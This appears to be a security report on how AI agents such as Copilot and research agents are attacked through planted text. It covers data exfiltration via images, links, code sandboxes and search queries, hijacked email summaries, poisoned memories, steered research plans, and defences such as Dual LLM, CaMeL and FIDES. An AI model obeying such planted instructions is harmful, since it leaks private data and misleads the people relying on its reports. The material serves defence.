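In the second leak, Copilot created a document containing a link with confidential data in its address, and saved the document to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services. A Microsoft service contacted the address one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even though the user had not opened the file or clicked the link. Cato saw this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.

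Cato thinks the requests came from automated link inspection, because their timing and technical details fit. If so, the data left during the inspection, which requires contacting the link's address. Saving a file can therefore send data outside even if nobody else has access to the folder.

The third leak used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs to analyse data or do calculations. Microsoft describes the sandbox where these programs run as an isolated virtual machine that prohibits incoming and outgoing traffic, but Cato observed code inside it sending confidential data directly to an outside server. Tamilselvan concludes that settings which tell programs how to connect cannot replace a block enforced by the network itself.

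Knight (2026), in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*, reports that another team that summer, at Rubrik Zero Labs, used a single Word document to break out of Copilot's sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud. An administrator should therefore treat a code sandbox as a possible way for data to leave until someone has tested it, even if the vendor's documentation says it has no network access.

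Cato reported its three findings between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed all of them on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

| ReLeak exit | Identifier | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |
| Generated files | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Image links | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |

Microsoft rated the sandbox flaw Critical, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10, and fixed it within 50 days. The other two fixes took at least 83 days. During that time, a customer who knew about the problem could not have patched it and would have had to disconnect Copilot from outside email or stop using the affected features.

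Cato knows of no customers affected by the three leaks, but a customer would have had trouble detecting any of them because Microsoft's servers made the final request in every case. Microsoft is better placed than Cato or the customers to know whether anyone exploited the leaks.

### How new features add exits

Faisal writes that as Copilot gained the ability to show images, write files and run code, each ability became a new way for data to leave. This describes the generated files and the code sandbox well. It also fits ShadowLeak, which depended on an agent that could both read Gmail and open web pages.

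Images differ because Copilot could already display them in 2025 and EchoLeak had already used them to leak data. The first ReLeak chain used another route through the same feature, and Microsoft closed that route 17 months after EchoLeak was disclosed. An exit, like a source, should therefore stay on the list after a vendor fixes a flaw in it.

The order of the disclosures also depends on where researchers chose to look, so it doesn't show when attackers could first use each route to get data out. But all three attacks began with an outside email that the model treated as instructions, and the ReLeak team concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. If vendors keep adding features faster than models learn to ignore such emails, customers will have to review the ways data can leave with every significant update.

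Private data can also leave through services that neither the AI provider nor the company that connected the agent runs. Many chat services fetch any link in a message to show a title and a preview image. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, warned that this could leak private data if a chatbot posted a link with the data in its address. The chat service would send the data as soon as the message appeared, without anyone clicking. PromptArmor found that the agent framework OpenClaw was exposed to this by default when used through the messaging app Telegram. On Slack, an app can switch off previews for the messages it posts.

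### Web search as an entrance and an exit

Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, measured how often an agent would leak data through the same tool it used to read the web. Their agent had only two tools, one to search a company's internal knowledge base and one to retrieve web pages. In their scenario, which closely resembles that of the supplier agent, an employee at an engineering firm looks for gear suppliers, and the agent finds a web page that an attacker has prepared.

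In the experiment, the knowledge base held a secret about a fictional project. The user asked the agent to summarise a blog post that contained the attacker's instructions, hidden from human readers. If the attack worked, the agent looked up the secret and sent it out by including it in a second web address, which it requested with the same web tool it had used to fetch the post.

Rall and colleagues tried 89 known attack templates in 12 variations each, which made 1,068 attempts per model. The success rate ranged from 0% to 72.4%.

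| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% |

Model size did not explain the differences. The version of Hermes 4 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) leaked in 6.0% of attempts, while the version with 405 billion leaked in 0.1%. Models from the same company tended to leak at similar rates, and Rall and colleagues suspect that each company's safety training matters more than size. If a vendor changes the underlying model, a customer could therefore go from almost no leaks to frequent ones without changing any connector.

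The experiment leaves out some difficulties a real attacker would face. The researchers sent the agent directly to the hostile page, whereas an attacker would first have to get the page into the agent's search results. They also added no defences beyond those built into each model. However, they tried each variation only once, and a real attacker could try again. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Even the 0% results cover only a fixed set of known attacks, so they do not show that a model would resist an attack designed for it.

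### Search queries that give away private facts

Private information can also leak when nobody has planted any instructions. A research agent writes search queries based on private documents it has read, then sends those queries to an outside search service. A series of these queries can reveal a lot even if each one reveals little.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured leaks of private data with 1,001 research tasks. Each task is a chain of questions in which the answer to one helps to form the next. In 790 of the tasks, the agent must use both a company's private documents and the web. The companies are fictional, so the tests don't expose anyone's data.

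In one example, an agent has to find out how much a grocery chain's online traffic grew in 2020. It searches the web twice for the chain's traffic growth, then finds the answer, 15%, in a private document. Its next question depends on that number, so it searches the web for something else that involves 15%. Anyone who sees all three queries can guess that the chain's traffic grew by 15%, although that fact doesn't appear in any single query.

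The researchers gave a second language model the agent's web queries, in order, and asked it to work out what the company knew. This observer did not see the private documents, the agent's reasoning or its final answer. It represents someone who runs or can monitor the search service, such as the search provider, a firm that logs the traffic or the maker of a browser extension.

Gurung and colleagues looked for three kinds of leak. In the mildest, the observer could tell what the agent was researching. In the second, the observer could answer specific questions about the private documents. In the most serious, the observer could state true facts about the documents without being asked any questions. Their main measure, "privacy leakage", is the share of tasks in which the observer got at least one private answer or fact wholly or partly right.

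For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, privacy leakage was 34.0%. A prompt that warned the model about leaks reduced this to 25.5%, mainly because the model made fewer web searches. The same prompt greatly reduced leakage in one larger model, Gemma4-31B, but had little effect in another, StepFun-3.5-Flash. Warning a model about leaks is therefore not a reliable way to prevent them.

Training the small model solely to do better research raised the share of chains it solved completely from 48.7% to 59.3%, but also raised privacy leakage to 51.8%. The trained model made more searches, which gave the observer more evidence for inferring private data.

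The researchers then trained the model to avoid leaks as well. During this training, a classifier estimated P, the probability that a set of queries revealed something private. After each new batch of queries, the training method calculated two costs:

- Direct cost = max(0, P(new batch) − 0.5)
- Combined cost = max(0, P(recent queries with the new batch) − max(P(recent queries without it), 0.5))

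The model received the larger of the direct and combined penalties. Suppose the classifier gives the earlier queries a probability of 0.4, the new batch 0.2 on its own, and all of them together 0.8. The direct penalty is zero because the new batch looks harmless on its own. The combined penalty is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the model is still penalized for what the new batch reveals in combination with the earlier queries.

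With this training, privacy leakage fell to 6.5%, and the model solved 58.1% of the chains. It made 5.1 searches per chain, compared with 3.8 for the original model, but its queries revealed less. Only 16.8% of them named the company, down from 42.9%, and 5.3% contained a percentage, down from 17.3%. Also removing every named person, company and place from the queries reduced leakage to 1.1%, but the share of solved chains fell to 52.6%.

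Measured leakage depends on the observer. On a sample of 100 tasks, a stronger model, Opus 4.7, found leaks in 52.0% of the original model's runs, while the study's usual observer found them in 38.3%. Privacy training greatly reduced both rates, but Opus 4.7 still found leaks in 14.3% of runs and the usual observer in 7.3%.

These rates probably overstate the danger in everyday use. Gurung and colleagues built the tasks to encourage leaks and let the observer see every query from a single task, with no unrelated traffic mixed in. They call this an upper-bound-style stress test. They also counted every private fact equally, though a company would care more about some than others. Their documents came from only three fictional companies, and they applied the privacy training only to small models.

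The agent's search queries can also expose private data to the search provider and anyone with access to its logs. If the supplier agent searched for casting firms that could beat a particular unit price by March, the query would reveal the manufacturer's target price and deadline. A supplier who sends a hostile email would not normally see these queries. A filter for hostile emails would not prevent this leak, because it would come from the agent's normal work.

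### The supplier agent's exits

The table assumes that an AI vendor hosts the supplier agent, that the shared drive and team chat are cloud services, and that staff read the weekly report in a browser. The supplier agent cannot currently send email or run code, but the table includes both abilities because a vendor update or a broader connector permission could add them.

| Exit | What could leave | Who sends it | Could the manufacturer's network controls see it? |
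|---|---|---|---|
| Opening web pages | Anything in the agent's context, placed in a web address | The AI vendor's servers | No |
| Web searches | Target prices, deadlines and the names of firms under consideration | The AI vendor's servers | No |
| Images in an answer or report | Anything the agent puts in the image's address | The reader's browser, perhaps followed by another service | Only the browser's request |
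| Links in the report | Anything the agent puts in the link's address | The reader's browser, after a click | Yes, if the reader is on the company's network or a managed device |
| Automatic checks on saved files | Anything in the address of a link in the report | The drive provider's servers | No |
| Link previews, if someone pastes a link from the report into the team chat | Anything in the link's address | The chat provider's servers | No |
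| The saved report itself | Rival quotes and contract terms, if an outsider can open the folder | The drive provider's servers, when the outsider opens the file | No, but the drive's access log may show it |
| Emails and calendar invitations, if the connectors allow the agent to send them | Whole messages and files | The mail or calendar provider's servers | Perhaps, if the company checks outgoing mail |
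| Code sandbox, if the vendor adds one | Any data the agent gives to the code | The AI vendor's servers | No |

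## Finding how the agent's report and records can be corrupted

Closing every exit for data would stop the supplier agent from leaking rival quotes, but a supplier could still influence the report the purchasing manager uses to place orders. The third task is to work out what text from outside could change in the agent's report and records, and where the team would notice. The damage takes four forms, which leave traces in different places.

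| Damage | What could happen at the manufacturer | Where the team could find it |
|---|---|---|
| False or incomplete summary | The report gives a wrong price or omits a delay | In the original email or file |
| Changed or deleted record | A contract's renewal date moves in the calendar | In the calendar's change history, if it keeps one |
| Poisoned memory | The agent favours one supplier week after week | In the agent's saved memories |
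| Steered research plan | The agent spends its searches on a question that suits one supplier | In the agent's log of searches and sources |

The agent can change records only if a connector lets it write to them, and outsiders can poison its memory only if the product saves information between sessions. But any research agent that reads outside text can produce a false summary or follow a plan steered by an attacker.

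### False and incomplete summaries

In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, tested how far hidden text in an email could change its summary. Gibney set up an Outlook add-in that sent each email to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and displayed the summary. The test used two versions of one email that looked virtually identical in Outlook, but one also contained hidden instructions, which made up nearly half of the text the model received.

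Gibney set the criteria for success in advance and summarised each version ten times. All ten summaries of the clean email included the right contact and the deadline of 21 August. All ten summaries of the altered email left out both and gave a false date in September and an invoice amount of €46,200, more than five times the real figure.

Nothing in the false summaries indicated that the email contained conflicting information, and the email looked normal except for some extra blank space. A reader would have had to compare the summary with the email to find the error, but most people use a summary to avoid reading the email.

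The perfect score comes from one email, one model and a program with no defences. Gibney also set the model's randomness to zero, so the ten runs were close to repeats of a single trial. The test shows that hidden text can completely replace the facts in a summary, but not how often this would happen in a commercial product.

Researchers have found the same weakness in commercial assistants. In July 2025, TechSpot reported that hidden text could make Gemini's email summaries in Gmail show a false warning about a compromised account. According to Android Authority, Google replied that it constantly trains its models not to respond to malicious instructions and that Gemini removes suspicious links from summaries. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security company Permiso found a similar weakness in Microsoft Copilot.

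Permiso got Copilot to display a convincing security alert in its summary of an email. Copilot behaved differently depending on whether the user asked for the summary in Outlook, in the Copilot pane or in Teams, so a good result in one doesn't show that the others are safe. Permiso calls the main danger "trust transfer". Many people would doubt a security warning in a stranger's email, but the same warning in Copilot's panel looks as if the system produced it.

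Omissions are harder to catch than false figures. The purchasing manager can check a suspicious price against the invoice, but if the report leaves out a supplier's warning about late deliveries, nothing in the report prompts a check. Checking the report's citations won't help either, because an omitted fact has no citation. Someone on the team could instead pick a few of the week's emails at random and look for their contents in the report.

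### Changed and deleted records

Anyone who doubts a summary can compare it with the original, but if the agent has changed the original, the comparison will seem to confirm the error.

The published evidence of such corruption consists of demonstrations and doesn't include success rates. In the calendar attacks by Nassi and colleagues, the assistant deleted an event. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the researchers altered a medical history that ChatGPT had stored, which led it to give harmful advice. Every later answer that relied on the altered history could be wrong, even if the user's question and all newly retrieved material were genuine.

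At the manufacturer, staff might not notice a changed renewal date until the contract had lapsed or renewed automatically. The calendar's history might show the change, but it would list the employee whose account the agent uses, so the change would look like routine work. A deleted event would be even harder to notice, because few people look for a meeting they have forgotten.

Before giving the agent write access, the team should find out which services keep old versions, how long they keep them, and whether the history distinguishes the agent's changes from the employee's. The team should also keep a second copy of important dates and prices where the agent cannot edit it.

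### Poisoned memory

Many assistants save facts and preferences from one conversation and add them to the context of later ones. Users then don't have to repeat themselves, but an instruction planted in the memory can affect conversations unrelated to its source.

ZombieAgent got past two restrictions that OpenAI had placed on ChatGPT's memory. The restrictions stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat after using connectors, and from opening an attacker's links from memory. But Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use connectors afterwards. If the user shared a file with ChatGPT, instructions in the file could also change the memory.

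After the user shared the file once, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in new chats. The demonstrated task was to leak data, but the altered medical history shows that a planted memory can also corrupt advice. Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a similar attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The attack combined three flaws, one of which let a web page write to Copilot's memory. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Copilot followed hidden instructions in it, saved the attacker's text as a memory, and returned a summary that looked normal. In one demonstration, Varonis planted a memory stating that a known software vulnerability posed no risk.

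Copilot's memories did not expire. Changing passwords, ending sessions and re-enrolling devices, which are standard responses to a compromised account, did not remove a planted memory. Varonis found that planting a memory left no trace that security tools would flag, and that the only record was in Copilot's memory settings, which users rarely open.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025. Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026 (CVE-2026-24301), and Varonis has seen no evidence that attackers exploited the flaw. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* recommends checking memory entries periodically. This advice still applies after the update, because blocking new entries doesn't necessarily remove old ones. Business products have had similar flaws. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers planted memories in Microsoft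 365 Copilot, one of a set of flaws that Microsoft has since patched (CVE-2026-24299).

Companies have already tried to plant favourable memories of themselves in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies written for this purpose. Many were behind a button for summarising a web page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with the company's text already in the input field, much as the link did in SearchLeak.

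All 31 were real businesses, including a security vendor, and ready-made tools were available to them. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many worked. It reports that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier cases in Copilot. The count still shows that ordinary companies will try this, and a supplier that wants a place in the weekly report has the same motive.

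A user may miss a poisoned memory because weeks can pass between the click and the biased answer, and because the entry may look like a preference the user once set. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references, but the same memory may influence the explanation. Repeating the question with memory switched off is a better test.

If the supplier agent doesn't need a memory, the team can leave the feature off. That won't remove every lasting effect, because the agent still rereads its own earlier reports.

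### Research plans steered by planted documents

A research agent chooses its next searches partly from what it has read, so a planted document can add a question to the agent's research plan as well as a claim to its evidence.

In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this with GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent. They chose 25 questions and wrote up to five misleading documents for each. In their web setting, the planted documents competed with real search results, and only the highest-ranked reached the agent.

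One question was about the state of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted documents falsely claimed that mainstream magnetic fusion had failed and that another approach, sonofusion, was taking over. The agent added sonofusion to its research plan, although the user had not asked about it. In that run, 77% of the agent's subtasks and 86% of what it retrieved reflected the planted story.

To measure the damage, Pan and colleagues took 30 claims from each report and had a language model judge which of them matched the planted documents. They gave each claim a weight from 4 to 8, according to how strongly they thought that type of claim would influence a reader:

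Score = total weight of the matching claims ÷ total weight of all the claims

A simple factual claim has a weight of 4, a causal claim 7, and a claim that frames the whole topic 8. If a report has 20 factual claims and 10 causal ones, and only four causal claims match the planted documents, the score is 28 ÷ 150, or 18.7%, although 13.3% of the claims match.

With five planted documents, the average score in the web setting was 26.4%. It was highest for questions about future trends, at 35.1%, and lowest for comparisons of methods, at 14.2%. The researchers chose the score's weights themselves and did not test them on readers. They also left out website reputation and search engines' spam filters, and regard the web scores as an upper bound.

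Pan and colleagues then separated the effect of the plan from the effect of the evidence. When they fixed the plan from a run with one planted document, the score was 14.1% whether the agent could retrieve one planted document or five. When they fixed the plan from a run with five planted documents, the score was 22.8% if the agent could retrieve only one and 29.5% if it could retrieve all five. The extra documents raised the score only if the plan already included questions that led to them.

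In tests with three planted documents, more thorough research did not correct the problem. The score stayed between 13% and 16% however many levels of follow-up research the agent did. The attacker's view appeared as an obvious slant in shallow research, but in deeper research more of it appeared as plain statements of fact, which a reader has less reason to question.

The agent's search log is the best place to look for signs that an attacker has steered its plan. At the manufacturer, someone could compare the searches with the original request and trace each new topic to the document that prompted it. A new topic isn't proof of an attack, since the agent's job includes following up on unexpected findings.

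### Thirteen words on a popular page

An outsider may be able to corrupt an agent's report by adding text to existing public pages, without creating any new documents. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that research agents often return to the same public pages for different questions on a topic. Many of these pages are forum threads, videos or encyclopedia articles that anyone can add text to.

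The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents, all using GPT-4o-mini. They placed software between each agent and its search tool that added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to one popular page per topic. This left the real web unchanged, and the added words had an effect only if the agent's own searches found the page.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports that cited it | Reports that named the invented entity | Reports that named it, among runs that retrieved the page |
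|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text, and Luo and colleagues repeat this. But the detailed results show that these figures belong in the last column. Across all runs, 34% to 61% of reports cited the page, and 22% to 37% named the invented entity.

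"Thirteen words on a page" also makes the attack sound more efficient than it was. In the main experiment, the agents saw only a search extract of about 25 words from each page, so the planted words made up about a third of what they read there. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues added about 130 words to the end of full forum threads, on up to three pages per topic. The planted text was then less than 4% of everything the agents retrieved, but 30% to 53% of the reports whose research included it named the invented entity.

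Results also depended on the topic. When the agents retrieved the altered page, they named an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. For two topics on dietary supplements, the agents almost never retrieved the altered page. In a separate test with 460 more varied questions about supplements, 10% of reports named a compound that does not exist. Zhang and colleagues ran this test after moderators of a supplements forum said people were already trying such manipulation there.

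The study did not attack commercial agents, since that would have meant publishing false material on the live web. It did compare their citations, and public pages of this kind made up 12.1% of those from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. These products may therefore differ a good deal in how exposed they are.

### Changing the standard of comparison

In the Peking University study by Luo and colleagues, an invented evaluation metric changed the agent's top recommendation. The researchers made up five products in each of 20 categories and set their merits, making one the best on three of four ordinary criteria. Without an attack, the agent chose that product every time. The attacker's product was third best.

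Each attack added three web pages. Some topics had plenty of other pages for the agent to read, and others had only a few.

| Planted material | Attacker's product came first: well-covered topics | Attacker's product came first: thinly covered topics |
|---|---|---|
| Pages praising the product | 0% | 6% |
| The same pages with an instruction to the AI | 5% | 1% |
| Pages introducing an invented metric | 16% | 28% |

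Praise for the product had little effect because most of the other pages contradicted it, but those pages didn't mention the invented metric, so they could not contradict that. This may also explain why comparisons of methods held up against Pan and colleagues' documents while product comparisons were vulnerable here, since a structured comparison protects against a slanted story but not against a false criterion in the comparison itself.

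Almost every report under this attack mentioned the invented metric, but it influenced some models more than others. On thinly covered topics, Qwen3.8-Flash chose the attacker's product in 47.5% of reports and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 7.5%. All of DeepSeek's reports included the metric, but it seldom decided the ranking. A team assessing an agent should therefore check both whether a doubtful claim appears in the report and whether it changes the recommendation.

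Luo and colleagues also tried asking the agent to cross-check its sources and distrust metrics that few of those sources used. For Qwen and DeepSeek together, this cut the attacker's success rate from 20.0% to 8.8%. But the agent also became less useful, choosing the right product in only 86.2% of runs without an attack, mostly because it often declined to choose.

Evidence is mixed on whether keeping the agent's plan close to the user's question helps. Pan and colleagues repeated the original question to the agent whenever it planned new searches, which cut their score from 38.5% to 18.3% on ten questions. Luo and colleagues discarded searches worded too differently from the original question, and the attacker's success stayed at 20.0%. The methods differ, so the second result doesn't refute the first. In Luo and colleagues' test, the agent often found the invented metric in its first round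 of searches, before a limit on follow-up questions could help.

An unfamiliar criterion is at least visible in the finished report, but readers may miss its importance because it sounds technical and every figure may match its source. The purchasing team can make it stand out by setting its own criteria beforehand, such as price, delivery record and defect rate, and then asking who proposed any others. Luo and colleagues did not test this precaution.

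### How a genuine citation can mislead

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an agent searched for Mexican restaurants in Austin, Texas. Its report recommended an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, and cited a genuine Reddit page about food in the city. The report's previous sentence cited the same page for two other restaurants. In a real attack, a reader who followed the link would find the recommendation on that page.

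Such a citation is accurate, but it shows only that somebody wrote the claim on that page. The planted claim gains credibility from the thread's reputation, which rests on many people's contributions, and gains more when the report repeats it in a neutral tone among correct claims. Citation-checking software would approve the sentence because it compares the report with the source and cannot determine whether the source is true.

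Luo and colleagues call this "citation laundering" and think a reader is unlikely to check any one citation in a long report. They also cite earlier research that found citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in answers from AI search engines. Readers used to loose citations may therefore overlook a bad one. A website could also show AI agents a different version of a page than it shows people, so someone who checked the citation would never see the text that misled the agent.

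In the supplier agent's report, a citation to the team mailbox may look like internal evidence even if a supplier sent the email. The report should name the source's author beside each important claim, for example "according to the supplier's email of 3 March". If several citations support a claim, the team should also check whether they all come from the same company, because documents that repeat one supplier's figure count as only one source.

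### What carries over from web pages to mail and shared documents

The three studies of steered research and planted recommendations used web pages, mostly in simulations. Their percentages do not predict what would happen in a company's mailbox or shared drive, but some of the mechanisms would probably work there too.

The retrieval rates in the 13-word study are the least relevant, because they depend on Google's rankings and on which public pages are popular. The supplier agent reads its mailbox every Friday, so a supplier's message can reach it without appearing on a popular page. But an email shows its sender, while the planted words in the study benefited from the reputation of a well-known page. A comment in a shared document, or a reply deep in a long email thread, is closer to what Zhang and colleagues tested.

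The effect on the research plan should carry over more directly, since an agent can take a new question from an email, or from an internal report as in Anand's example, as easily as from a web page. Pan and colleagues also tested a case where the attacker controlled the agent's document store, and two or three documents were enough for a high score. But the planted documents faced no competing evidence in that test, whereas a shared drive normally holds many genuine files that a supplier cannot change.

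Prompt injection had weak results in Luo and colleagues' experiment, but this should not reassure anyone who connects a mailbox. Their agent could weigh the planted pages against many others that disagreed. Gibney's summariser had only one email, and the hidden instructions succeeded every time. The comparison is rough because the tests also used different models and had different goals. But Gibney's test is the closer match for many facts in a supplier report, such as a new price or a delivery date, because they come from a single email.

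The invented metric may be more dangerous in private research than on the open web. It worked better overall when the agent had few other pages to read, and a purchasing team may have very little independent information about a small supplier. The best protection is evidence that suppliers cannot write, such as the manufacturer's own record of when goods arrived and how many were faulty. The agent can compare a supplier's claims with that record, provided that the agent has no permission to change it.

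## Isolating outside text from the agent's decisions

In an ordinary research agent, the model that reads a supplier's email also decides what the agent does next. Input isolation assigns reading and deciding to separate components, so an attacker who manipulates the reading model through outside text still can't choose the agent's actions. Marking outside text in the model's context doesn't provide this protection, because the same model still does both.

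In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. This includes delayed effects, such as a link in a summary that later leaks private data. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so their designs restrict what an agent can do.

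### The two-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a design with two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller runs the tools and passes material between the models.

If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the work goes like this:

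1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email.
2. The controller stores the email under a name, VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model never receives the email's text. It never receives the quarantined model's summary either, because that model might have copied a hostile instruction into it. Willison allows one exception, for answers from a fixed list. If the quarantined model only has to classify an email as an invoice or something else, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

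Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build than an ordinary assistant and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model removes the protection. The user also still reads the summary, so an attacker could use a hostile email to influence what it says and persuade the user to give away private data.

### Six patterns and what each gives up

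Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, one of which is Willison's.

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of approved actions and never sees their results | Reacting to anything it finds | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Adding or dropping steps because of what it reads | Change the content that those calls handle, such as the body of an email |
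| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and another component combines the answers | Reading the documents side by side | Cause a false answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model reads | Planning from the full text | Distort what the quarantined model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Departing from the program | Change the values that the program handles |
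| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into an action, such as a database query | Returning to the user's original wording | Influence that first action, if it arrived in the prompt |

Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's own prompt, where SearchLeak's instructions arrived. The other designs mainly deal with text the agent retrieves.

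For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute. For a product recommender, they use map-reduce. The supplier agent reads mail and also recommends products, so it would probably need a combination of these patterns.

An action selector would be the safest choice but could not write a supplier report, because it never receives its search results. In the remaining designs, outside text can't add a step to the agent's work but can still change the content those steps process.

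### CaMeL: a program written from the request alone

In the two-model pattern, the quarantined model's output can become an input to a tool. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains why researchers at Google DeepMind saw this as a flaw. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, and the quarantined model finds the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, so the assistant sends the document to the attacker while still following its plan.

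CaMeL, a defense that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, records where every value came from. In Willison's example, the user wants to send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting, and Bob's address is in the user's last email.

1. **Program.** The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. At this point it has seen the user's request and nothing from the mailbox.
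2. **Fetching.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches labels that record its source and who may read it.
3. **Reading.** A quarantined model looks for Bob's address in the email. The program accepts only an answer in the format of an email address.
4. **Labelling.** The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from an untrusted email.
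5. **Policy check.** Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the rule for the email tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the address is one the user's policy already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user.

The labels and rules work outside both models, so a persuasive email has no effect on them. The design also helps with privacy. The privileged model never sees the mail, so a company could rent a powerful model from a cloud provider for planning and run a smaller one on its own computers to read the mail.

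However, somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden and the risk that users who get too many approval requests will approve them all. Willison found even the rules for ordinary cloud accounts hard to master after two decades of work on application security, and was nervous about leaving such rules to users.

### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

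Microsoft's FIDES uses similar parts but doesn't fix the whole program in advance. Its planner chooses one action at a time and can take earlier results into account. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data an integrity label, which records whether it is trusted, and a secrecy label, which lists who may read it. When the agent combines several pieces of data, the labels combine too:

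- **Integrity:** the result is trusted only if every input is trusted.
- **Secrecy:** only people who may read every input may read the result, so readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Suppose the purchasing team and supplier A are allowed to read A's quote, and the team and supplier B are allowed to read B's. Only the team is allowed to read a table that compares the two quotes.

FIDES checks these labels before each tool call, using two basic policies:

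- The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the decision to act and the inputs to the action are trusted.
- The agent may send data somewhere only if everyone who would receive it may read it.

A company can use either policy or both. With the secrecy policy alone, a hostile email could still steer the agent, but the agent could not send the comparison table to supplier A. The company can also relax the integrity policy for particular inputs, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in the body.

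If the planner read an untrusted email directly, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted, and it could no longer take consequential actions. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables and shows the planner only data that would not make the planner's labels stricter. The planner can use a quarantined model to answer questions about a hidden email. It can also open the email itself, but most actions are then blocked.

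The labels do not cover what an outsider could infer from the agent's behaviour. If the supplier agent visited A's website only when B was late with a delivery, A could learn about B's delays from its own visitor log, even though no request contained private data. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially require barring the agent from any publicly visible action once it had read something private.

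### Task completion on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks where testers can plant hostile instructions. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack. The last column shows the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks | Tasks that depend on what the agent reads |
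|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |
| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | |

The ordinary agent did well in the travel tasks even with the checks, because the policies let many travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted text. In the other tasks, the checks stopped it from doing much of its work, and FIDES was able to do some of that work by hiding text from the planner. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over an ordinary agent with the same checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

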